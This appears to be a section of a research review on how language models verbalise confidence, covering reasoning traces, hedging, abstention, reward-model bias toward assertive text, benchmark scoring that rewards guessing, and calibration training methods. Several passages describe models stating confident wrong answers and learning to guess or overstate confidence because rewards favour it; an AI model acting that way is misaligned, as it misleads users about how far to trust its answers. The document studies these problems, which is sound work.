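### How reasoning changes the number

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, with ordinary assistants built on the same four base models. In 33 of 36 comparisons across six sets of questions, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better on every measure of calibration and discrimination. Greater accuracy doesn't explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% against 64%), yet its stated confidence was better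 calibrated (ECE of 0.21 against 0.25) and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.72 against 0.64).

In the other three comparisons, the ordinary model had the higher AUC, apparently because the questions were multiple-choice and the options gave it evidence about whether its answer was right. Its stated confidence tended to be 95% when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and the model had to pick the closest one.

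To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers edited the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its confidence again. These are the results on trivia, where its accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%:

| Trace available to the model | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 |
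| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicitly reflecting on confidence in the reasoning trace had little effect on calibration. Considering other answers had much more, and when the trace went straight to its conclusion, the stated confidence was about as badly calibrated as with no trace. Removing hedges such as "maybe" from the trace made the model overconfident. Its stated confidence was then almost always 95% or 65%, but those two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than its original range had.

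Ordinary assistants also became better calibrated when given three sample traces to imitate. GLM-4's expected calibration error on trivia fell from 0.15 to 0.03. But adding "Wait" to the end of a trace to make a model keep reasoning didn't reliably help. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 did slightly worse at high reasoning effort (0.121) than at its standard setting (0.117), though both beat low effort (0.141). The reasoning model whose traces the researchers edited still rarely stated confidence below 55%.

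Nakkiran's team found that step-by-step reasoning worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics. But they measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, so the percentages a model states could become more accurate even if that frequency became less accurate.

### "I don't know" and two other ways to express doubt

An "I don't know" reduces a scale of confidence to a yes-or-no signal, and the reader can't see the threshold. One model might decline to answer whenever its confidence is below 80%, another only when it is below 20%. Some refusals also have nothing to do with doubt. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for particular words from well-known books, most of the refusals concerned copyright. They also cite Kirichenko and others, who found with a 2025 test called AbstentionBench that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining questions that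 have no answer. This kind of training improves stated percentages, but it may make refusals a less reliable sign of doubt.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares hedges, abstention and numbers using short stories in which logic determines how sure an answer should be. In one example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. The test compares the confidence expressed with what the evidence in the story supports, so it requires neither factual knowledge nor an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence.

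The researchers gave 450 stories to Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The clues determined the answer in 150 stories but not in the other 300. With one prompt, the model had to complete a sentence beginning "The pencil", so it had to choose a verb such as "is" or "might". With another, it had to answer "I don't know" if the information was insufficient. With a third, it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as certain.

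The model was consistently certain when it should have been. In the other 300 stories, where it should have been uncertain, it was certain in 14% of its sentences, 27% of its answers under the abstention prompt and 80% of its scores. The 14% excludes 61 replies that listed the possible places or repeated the clues. Counting those as uncertain lowers it to 11%. The model answered "I don't know" to 218 of the 300 stories and gave a score of 5 to 241, so for at least 159 stories it said "I don't know" under one prompt and gave a 5 under another.

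The wording of the numeric prompt may have widened the gap. The model had to rate its confidence in "the answer" without first giving one, and a 5 could be a reasonable rating if the answer was "it might be". Even so, someone who saw only the scores could hardly have told the two kinds of story apart.

The researchers then looked for the source of the difference inside the model. They replaced parts of the network with transcoders, which are trained substitutes made of units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They searched for features that were more active in one kind of story and pushed the next word towards "is" (certainty features) or "might" (uncertainty features). Amplifying 20 of the uncertainty features by a factor of 2.5 corrected about 94% of the sentences that had wrongly sounded certain. Switching them off removed the hedge from every sentence that had correctly contained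 one. Switching off the 20 leading certainty features changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model uses firm wording by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default.

The same features affected abstention. Tripling their activity changed 30 of the 82 answers the model had wrongly committed to into "I don't know", but lowered only one of the 241 confidence scores of 5 it had given to wrong answers. In those 241 cases the model had already given "5" an average probability of 0.95, which the researchers think was too high for the boost to shift. Hedging and abstaining therefore seem to rely on some of the same features in this model, while its numeric scores barely respond to them.

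This evidence comes from one small model. The researchers tripled the features' activity only where the model had already made a mistake, so these corrections don't show whether the boost would also add hedges to answers that don't need them. The stories also contain all the relevant information, so a separate test would be needed to show whether the same features respond when a model is unsure of a fact it has to recall, such as a birthday.

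### Why researchers resample a trace step by step

A reasoning trace gives readers far more wording to judge than a hedge or number, and users often take it as evidence that the model deliberated. Gani and colleagues tested whether the wording of traces follows the model's confidence, using seven models and five datasets in mathematics, science, law, story comprehension and general expert knowledge. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and used a language model to score how decisive each step sounded.

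Repeating a question and comparing the replies can help gauge a model's confidence in a short fact, such as a birthday, but it works badly for the steps in a reasoning trace. A second attempt may reach the same answer by a different route, so a step with no counterpart in the first attempt doesn't indicate doubt. Later steps also depend on earlier ones; "So x = 4" may follow necessarily from the equation above it and make no sense without it.

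The researchers therefore kept the question and all preceding steps fixed and had the model continue from that point ten times. They measured a step's confidence as the share of continuations consistent with what the model originally wrote there. To limit computation, they did this for at most 20 steps per trace.

The result measures how strongly the model favours its next step given everything it has already written, including any mistakes. In one test story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the model is asked where Charles would look for it. The right answer is the passenger cabin, where the logbook is normally kept. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and answered "cockpit", and resampling gave it a confidence of 1.0. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote 147 steps and answered correctly, but its confidence was only 0.54.

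### Verdicts that depend on the estimate

Gani and colleagues also used two estimates that don't require resampling. One combines token probabilities with hidden states, and low confidence in an early step lowers its estimates for later steps. The other measures how sharply the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated. It takes the five most probable tokens at each point, averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities, divides by 8, and caps the result at 1.

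The choice of 8 as the divisor affects the faithfulness score, which depends on the size of the gap between decisiveness and confidence. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and the next four have 0.0025 each. Dividing by 8 gives a confidence of 0.60, while dividing by 6 would give 0.80. A firmly worded step would then look more faithful, even though the model and the text were the same. The researchers chose 8 to suit the range of values in preliminary tests, which is practical, but the result is still not a probability.

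For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average faithfulness was 0.771 by the hidden-state estimate, 0.784 by the token estimate and 0.660 by resampling. QwQ-32B scored 0.734, 0.759 and 0.674. The smaller model scored higher on the first two estimates but lower on resampling.

These scores come from a variant of cMFG that averages only over the range of confidence a model shows, so the usual baseline of 0.5 doesn't apply. A model whose confidence ran from 0.6 to 1.0 would score 0.8 if it worded every step with complete certainty. A score of 0.78 is therefore weak evidence that wording follows confidence.

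Correlations avoid this problem, and they differ even more. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token estimate but only 0.10 with resampling. Gani and colleagues think this is because the token estimate stays close to the surface of the text. If so, we should expect it to agree somewhat with the wording.

A single trace shows the disagreement. QwQ-32B was asked whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision, and it correctly said no after some hesitation. Its reasoning steps had an average decisiveness of 0.57. Its confidence was 0.68 by the token estimate, 0.73 by the hidden-state estimate and 0.88 by resampling. The hesitant wording was therefore either fairly faithful or much too cautious, depending on the estimate used.

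### Decisive steps and wrong answers

The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sounded fairly decisive even on tests where it almost always failed. Its results on three of the five datasets were:

| Test | Right answers | Decisiveness | Hidden-state estimate | Token estimate | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 62.8% | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 76.2% | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.674 | 0.746 |
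| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 6.3% | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |

The model sounded slightly more decisive on Humanity's Last Exam than on LegalBench, even though it was right about twelve times as often on LegalBench. It did sound less decisive on Humanity's Last Exam than on AIME, which has easier questions, so a reader who compared only those two might think that the wording gave some warning of errors.

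The 0.68 is an average over all the steps, many of which may restate the question or do a routine calculation, so it doesn't mean that the model claimed a 68% chance of being right. A trace can fail because of one bad assumption even if almost all its steps are true and firmly worded. If each of 20 steps had an independent 95% chance of being right and the answer needed all of them, the answer would be right only 36% of the time. Hesitant steps can also lead to a correct answer, as when a model considers three possibilities and rejects two.

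In the examples that Gani and colleagues gave the judge, the statement "not enough information" counts as fully decisive, so a step that admits a gap can raise the average decisiveness score.

All three estimates of the model's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam were also between 0.65 and 0.73. By these estimates, its wording matched its confidence reasonably well on average, but both were poor predictors of whether its answers were right, so matching the wording more closely to its confidence wouldn't have warned readers about wrong answers.

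A hesitant trace can also mislead, because a model that writes "wait" and "maybe" may still be confident in its answer. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions trained on long reasoning traces in mathematics and science. On a set of graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its hidden-state confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The new traces contained more self-questioning and correction, which the model seems to have learned partly as a style. This is compatible with the better percentages that Yoon and colleagues found, since they compared the final number with accuracy, while Gani and colleagues compared the wording in the trace with internal confidence.

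Prompts that ask for faithful hedging barely changed the scores, even though one of them had worked on models without reasoning traces. Greater size didn't clearly help either. The largest model, the full DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, was run on only two of the five tests, using only the token estimate. It was more accurate and less decisive than the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its traces, but its faithfulness score was lower on Humanity's Last Exam (0.736 versus 0.785) and about the same on the other test.

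All seven models date from 2025 or earlier. Researchers could download and run them, so they had access to the hidden states and token probabilities used for two of the estimates. Companies rarely provide either for their commercial models. Resampling needs only text, so researchers could also use it on those models if the company shows the full trace and lets them restart it partway through.

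## How training shapes expressed confidence

Training on long reasoning traces can make a model's wording more hesitant even as its internal confidence rises. Other parts of training push the wording towards sounding sure. Researchers have looked for the causes in the text that models learn from, the people and reward models that judge their answers, and the tests developers use to compare models. They have also tried to correct the wording by changing what training rewards or by editing finished answers.

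### Certainty in the training text

Models might sound sure simply because people on the internet do. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, examined posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in a widely used collection of pretraining text called the Pile. They counted how often four phrases occurred per million words:

| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
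|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People who answered questions used the tentative phrases about four times as often as the firm ones, so the text on these sites, at least, isn't simply overconfident. But even the tentative phrases appeared only about once every 2,300 words of answers. Although there are many other ways to hedge, a model that learned to write like this would probably still make mostly plain statements.

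The phrases also had little to do with how sure the writers were. People asking for help often wrote "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering wrote "I think this should work" to be polite. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 meant complete certainty.

GPT-3 seems to have picked up these habits. When Zhou and colleagues started its answers to trivia questions with "I'm certain it's", it got 42% right, compared with 56% on the same questions when they used "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Over four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% with tentative openings and 40% with firm ones. GPT-4's accuracy on trivia differed in the same direction, but only by about three percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people use such phrases. Since the researchers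 supplied the phrases, their experiment can't show when a model would hedge on its own. But it gives little reason to expect that pretraining alone would teach a model to say "certain" when it is most likely to be right.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In preference training, people compare or score answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the assistant will learn to sound confident.

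Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters make this mistake. They gave several models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

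Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings from a separate group of crowdworkers. Part of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because the instruction to sound uncertain also told the model to respond as if it didn't know the topic. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. A rater could fairly mark this answer down regardless of its tone. The result for missed errors is better evidence of bias, because the researchers could compare the crowdworkers' labels with their own.

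They also compared two models at similar levels of rated quality. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Command, a model made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. They call this preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness more than quality, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

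Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared GPT-3 at different stages of training. The base model and the version trained on example responses used more hedges than expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain". The version trained on human preferences did the reverse, and Llama 2's chat models showed a similar shift relative to their base models. This fits Nakkiran's finding that preference training made one model's intrinsic confidence much less calibrated, although Zhou and colleagues measured wording rather than intrinsic confidence.

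The researchers then examined a public reward model and the human judgements behind it. On questions about capital cities, the reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, firm markers 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that a difference in score corresponds to a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

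On this reading, the difference of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges means a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain statement. The actual raters' preference was far weaker: hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and in direct comparisons they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the raters' texts also differed in many other ways, which would dilute the effect of a hedge. Still, the reward model may have greatly exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of hedges.

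The raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with firm markers. So preference training of this kind would mainly teach a model to leave out hedges. This is consistent with the lack of hedging that Yona and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini under ordinary prompts.

Reward models can also favour answers that state high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of an answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer had lost to another in the original data. When the losing answer was given a high score and the winning answer a low one, the reward models chose the losing answer much more often than before. Existing preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had probably learned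 a more general preference for confident text. Two assistants also gave their own answers mostly high scores after preference training, whereas their earlier versions used more of the scale.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also train and select models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing, even when it is unlikely to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) argues that this scoring is a major reason why models keep guessing after post-training. Only one of the ten popular evaluations it reviewed gave any credit for "I don't know".

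Taking a point off for each error reverses the incentive. The same guess now earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

on average, and abstaining is better. If the penalty for an error is k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)k, which is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and his co-authors want the mainstream tests to state the penalty in their instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer. They think that adding separate tests for hallucination would achieve little as long as the most prominent ones still reward guessing.

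OpenAI's plain-language account of the research compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher under the usual scoring rule, even though it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. This comparison doesn't show that the scoring rule caused o4-mini to guess. Testing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

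The argument also explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges. A test that grades only the answer gives "I think it was 1961" the same mark as "It was 1961", so a model gains nothing by dropping "I think" or by saying it only when it is unsure.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honest probabilities

Instead of setting a threshold, training can score the probability that a model states. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, as in the Brier score. On average the penalty is

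p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the model can affect only (q − p)², which reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%.

Squaring the distance between q and the outcome matters because a model trained on the unsquared distance would learn to claim complete certainty that its answer is right or wrong. The average unsquared penalty is p + q(1 − 2p), which is smallest at q = 0 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right and at q = 1 for one with a 60% chance.

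The squared penalty alone has a different flaw. When a model states its true probability, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could avoid all penalties by writing nonsense and giving it 0%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues prevent this by combining the penalty with the usual point for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

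reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong − (q − outcome)²

For a model that states its true probability, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model still earns the most by giving its most probable answer. A logarithmic penalty wouldn't guarantee this, because it has no upper limit. Under that penalty, a model that honestly stated 30% confidence would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence.

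Damani and his co-authors found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, whereas RLCR improved it substantially without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions the model hadn't been trained on. However, the method needs questions with known answers, and it trains the confidence score that the model states after reasoning, so the sentences around that score can sound as firm as before.

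Leng and colleagues offer two remedies that need no answer key. One retrains the reward model to give higher rewards to high confidence scores on answers that raters chose and to low scores on answers they rejected. On school mathematics problems, this lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training. Scores on two general tests of chat ability hardly changed. However, the method relies on the raters' judgement, so if they chose a wrong answer because it sounded authoritative, the reward model is trained to reward high confidence in that answer.

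The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It takes the score r for the answer without its stated confidence s, compares it with a running average, and calculates

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer scoring 2 earns a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence, but only 1.2 if it states 10%. An answer scoring 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. This penalises misplaced confidence, but the reward changes linearly with stated confidence, so the model's best choice is always 0% or 100%. A model that thinks its answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below does best by stating 100%. The method could therefore correct overconfidence on poor answers without teaching a model to state 60%.

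### Training against a reader

A reward can also depend on how the wording affects a reader. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models on trivia questions, using a second model as a listener that accepted or rejected each answer. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. The trained model can thus learn from any feature of the text that affects acceptance, such as tone or detail, without a list of approved hedges.

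When people took the listener's place in a test, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers than before the training and about as many right ones. The trained models hedged more. They also declined to answer more often when they were likely to be wrong, though nobody had directly trained them to do so. The signal is still coarse. Answers with a 60% and a 95% chance of being right are both worth accepting, so the training puts little pressure on the models to make them sound different.

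*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer signal and applies it to whole paragraphs. A model writes a passage on a subject, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is higher when the reader gives more probability to the true answer. For example, the model might write that a politician was probably born in the 1950s. A reader asked for her year of birth would then spread the probability over that decade, and the model would receive a higher reward than if it had confidently named the wrong year.

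Models trained this way led to better calibrated forecasts than models trained only for factual accuracy, with about the same accuracy. Like LACIE, the method needs questions with known answers, and it depends on a model that interprets text as people would. If the simulated reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and people take it to mean 80%, training will teach the model to use the word in a way that conveys too much confidence to people.

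### Matching hedges to repeated answers

All of these methods except Leng's judge the model's confidence by whether its answers are correct. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema and colleagues use only the model's own answers. They measure how consistent the answers are across repeated samples, add hedges to match, and fine-tune the model on the results. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so any set of questions can be used.

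They reported that their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, brought wording closer to sampling consistency while preserving accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, however, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) say that the fixed sentence patterns in the method's training data led to repetitive hedging, especially in long answers, and that the models still hedged poorly where their confidence was low. They also measured a large loss of accuracy on one model, Qwen3-8B.

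Fixed training examples have a further problem, which Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. The right hedge depends on how consistently the model gives an answer, but training changes that consistency. If a model gives an answer in 40% of samples, "I think, but I'm not sure" is a faithful label for it. Training on that example may also raise the rate to 90%, in which case the hedge understates the model's confidence.

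Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it scores fresh answers from the current model. Liu and colleagues had models attach a confidence score to every sentence and rewarded scores that matched its sampling consistency. The reward also counted correctness, calibration against the truth and format. The new element was a second judgement. The model had to predict what share of its sentences had faithful scores, and the researchers compared this prediction with the actual share:

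Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the researchers multiplied the part of the training signal that rewards faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model more accurately predicts the share of its sentences that are scored as faithful. Suppose two answers are both 0.2 above average, and 80% of the sentences in each are scored as faithful. If the model predicted 80% for one and 30% for the other, Z is 1 and 0.75, and the signals become 0.40 and 0.35. Training reinforces both answers, but slightly favours the one the model judged correctly. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no such bonus.

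The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten question sets. They measured faithfulness with their own revision of cMFG, which allows for models that use only part of the confidence range. The Brier scores are for intrinsic confidence.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
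| None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Faithful uncertainty tuning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

With metacognitive feedback, both models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61) did with a MetaFaith prompt, though those two larger models were much more accurate. The improvement carried over from PopQA to mathematics and science, so a simple rule such as hedging on obscure names wouldn't explain it.

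The paper's headline gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen3-8B. The gain is large partly because ordinary reinforcement learning left that model slightly less faithful than no training at all. Llama's gain was 9%, and its Brier score was worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.26 against 0.20). The researchers reported results from the best training settings for each experiment, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the gains could be smaller with other settings or larger models.

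### Rewriting the finished answer

The scores in that table are for answers that state confidence as numbers, which most users wouldn't want after every sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replace the numbers with suitable hedges and smooth out the text. Faithfulness was almost unchanged, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. When people compared the rewritten answers with those from faithful uncertainty tuning, they preferred the rewritten ones more than 95% of the time on average for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit. A developer can also change the style of hedging for doctors or schoolchildren without training the main model again. But every answer has to pass through another model, which could change more than how confidence is expressed.

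Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the original model untouched and do everything by rewriting. Their system works as follows:

1. Several language models estimate how confident an answer sounds. The system records the average and how much the estimates vary.
2. A formula fitted to questions with known answers converts that average into a better estimate of the chance that the answer is right.
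3. The system looks up hedges that convey about this level of confidence, in a list that language models have scored in advance.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those hedges.

On three sets of questions and five models, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% when the test questions resembled those used to fit the formula. It also improved what Yeh and colleagues call faithfulness by up to 66%. Unlike Yona and Liu, they call an answer faithful if learning whether it was right would barely change the reader's belief, so a firmly worded wrong answer is unfaithful even if the model would repeat it every time.

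The formula changes the level of confidence but normally keeps the answers ranked in the same order, which limits what rewriting an answer's tone can achieve. If a model states all its answers equally firmly, the formula lowers their confidence equally, and the reader gets the uniform hedge from the first section's example. The system can instead start from token probabilities or repeated answers, which may distinguish between answers that sound the same, but this requires access to those probabilities or time to sample more answers.

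### The model's own state or the chance of being right

These methods differ in what a hedge is meant to reflect. Eikema's method and, for the most part, Liu's train wording or scores to match the model's intrinsic confidence. RLCR, LACIE, Band's method and Yeh's rewriting are meant to match the chance that an answer is right. The two aims mostly agree if the model's intrinsic confidence is well calibrated, but they conflict when the model is confident and wrong.

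Suppose a model gives the same answer every time to each of 1,000 questions. It gets 870 of 900 ordinary questions right, but only 30 of 100 questions that involve popular misconceptions, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital. A perfectly trained model would express the following confidence under each aim:

| | Ordinary questions | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 97% | 30% |
| Following the model's own state | Certain | Certain |
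| Following the chance of being right, if the model can tell the two kinds apart | 97% | 30% |
| Following the chance of being right, if it can't | 90% | 90% |

The wording in the second row doesn't warn readers that "The capital is Sydney" may be false. The wording in the third row does, but that warning depends on a signal that separates the misconceptions from the ordinary questions, and models have limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without such a signal, a model can at best state its average accuracy, which leaves the reader of the Sydney answer nearly as misled as before.

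The 90% also depends on the mix of questions. If users asked about misconceptions as often as about anything else, the model would be right only 63% of the time and its wording would be overconfident, though the model had not changed. The statement "I would give this answer again" would still be true. This is a strong argument for Yona and colleagues' position. They compare the model to a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis, even though she is sometimes wrong about both. They would leave confident errors to the continuing work of giving models more knowledge, which they see as complementary to their own.

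Their position depends on what readers understand by "I am confident". Patients take a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis as evidence about their illness, not just as a sign that she would repeat it tomorrow, because doctors who are sure are usually right. Readers who draw the same inference from a poorly calibrated model will be misled, even if its wording faithfully reflects its intrinsic confidence. The better a developer can preserve or restore the calibration of that confidence, the less it matters whether the wording is meant to match it or to match the model's accuracy.

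An objection to both aims is that users prefer decisive answers, which may partly explain why raters mark hedges down. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, where users have more to lose from a false answer than in creative writing. They add that a hedge needn't interrupt a long answer. A model can flag one date or one line of code and state the rest plainly.

### What developers ask for in writing

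OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both companies ask for honest expressions of uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec says that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than confidently stating something that may be wrong. The first version, from May 2024, also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

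This order depends on whether the answer is true, so it is closer to the second of the two aims. It also penalises errors in a way that most tests don't. But a model couldn't work out from the order alone when to hedge. If the five outcomes were worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and p were the chance of being right, a confident answer would earn 4p points on average, a hedged one 1 + 2p, and no answer 2. A confident answer would earn the most if p were above 50%, and not answering would earn the most if p were below 50%, so hedging would never be the best choice. If a hedged right answer were worth 3.5 points instead of 3, hedging would be best when p was between 40% and 67%. Whether training on such a ranking produced any hedges would therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which the ranking doesn't specify.

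In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to be transparent about its confidence. Calibration concerns how confidence relates to the facts, and transparency concerns how wording relates to confidence. If a model is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so firmly, it is being transparent about its confidence, but the error counts against its calibration.

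## Experiments on how readers take hedges and plain statements

Even if a model's hedges matched its confidence perfectly, they would mislead readers who took them to mean something else. Psychologists studied how people interpret hedges for decades before chatbots existed, and the problems they found with human speakers also apply to machines.

### How people take each other's hedges

In the 1980s, Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and their colleagues measured the probabilities that people attach to words such as "likely" and "doubtful". In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) conclude from this literature that each person interprets such phrases fairly consistently, but different people can interpret the same phrase very differently.

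Suppose "likely" means 60% to one reader and 80% to another, and a model uses it for claims that are right 70% of the time. The average of the two interpretations is right, but the word conveys too little confidence to the first reader and too much to the second, and no choice of words can be calibrated for both.

Publishing definitions only partly solves this problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" in its reports as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu and others found in 2014 that laypeople in many countries still read the panel's phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than it intended.

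People also judge the speaker, and they tend to believe confident speakers until errors come to light. In mock-trial experiments published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an exposed error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it than if the witness had been unsure.

### Belief in the answer, belief about the system, and reliance

Experiments with chatbots measure several things that are easy to confuse. A full account of how a reader takes a statement needs three of them: how sure the reader thinks the system is, how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right (perceived confidence), and whether the reader acts on it (reliance). Suppose a chatbot writes, "I'm certain that the capital of Australia is Sydney." A reader who knows that it's Canberra may think the system is sure but wrong. Another reader may give the answer only a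 60% chance of being right but use it in a pub quiz because checking would take too long.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behaviour. People may rely on a system they don't fully trust because they want to save time or think they would do worse on their own. A change in wording can therefore change what readers believe without changing what they do.

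### Estimating whether an answer is right

To measure perceived confidence, Steyvers and colleagues showed each of 301 American participants 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

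The researchers measured the models' confidence on 14,042 exam questions and 5,000 trivia questions, then selected about 350 for each model so that its confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. As a result, participants saw unusually many doubtful answers, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the selected questions.

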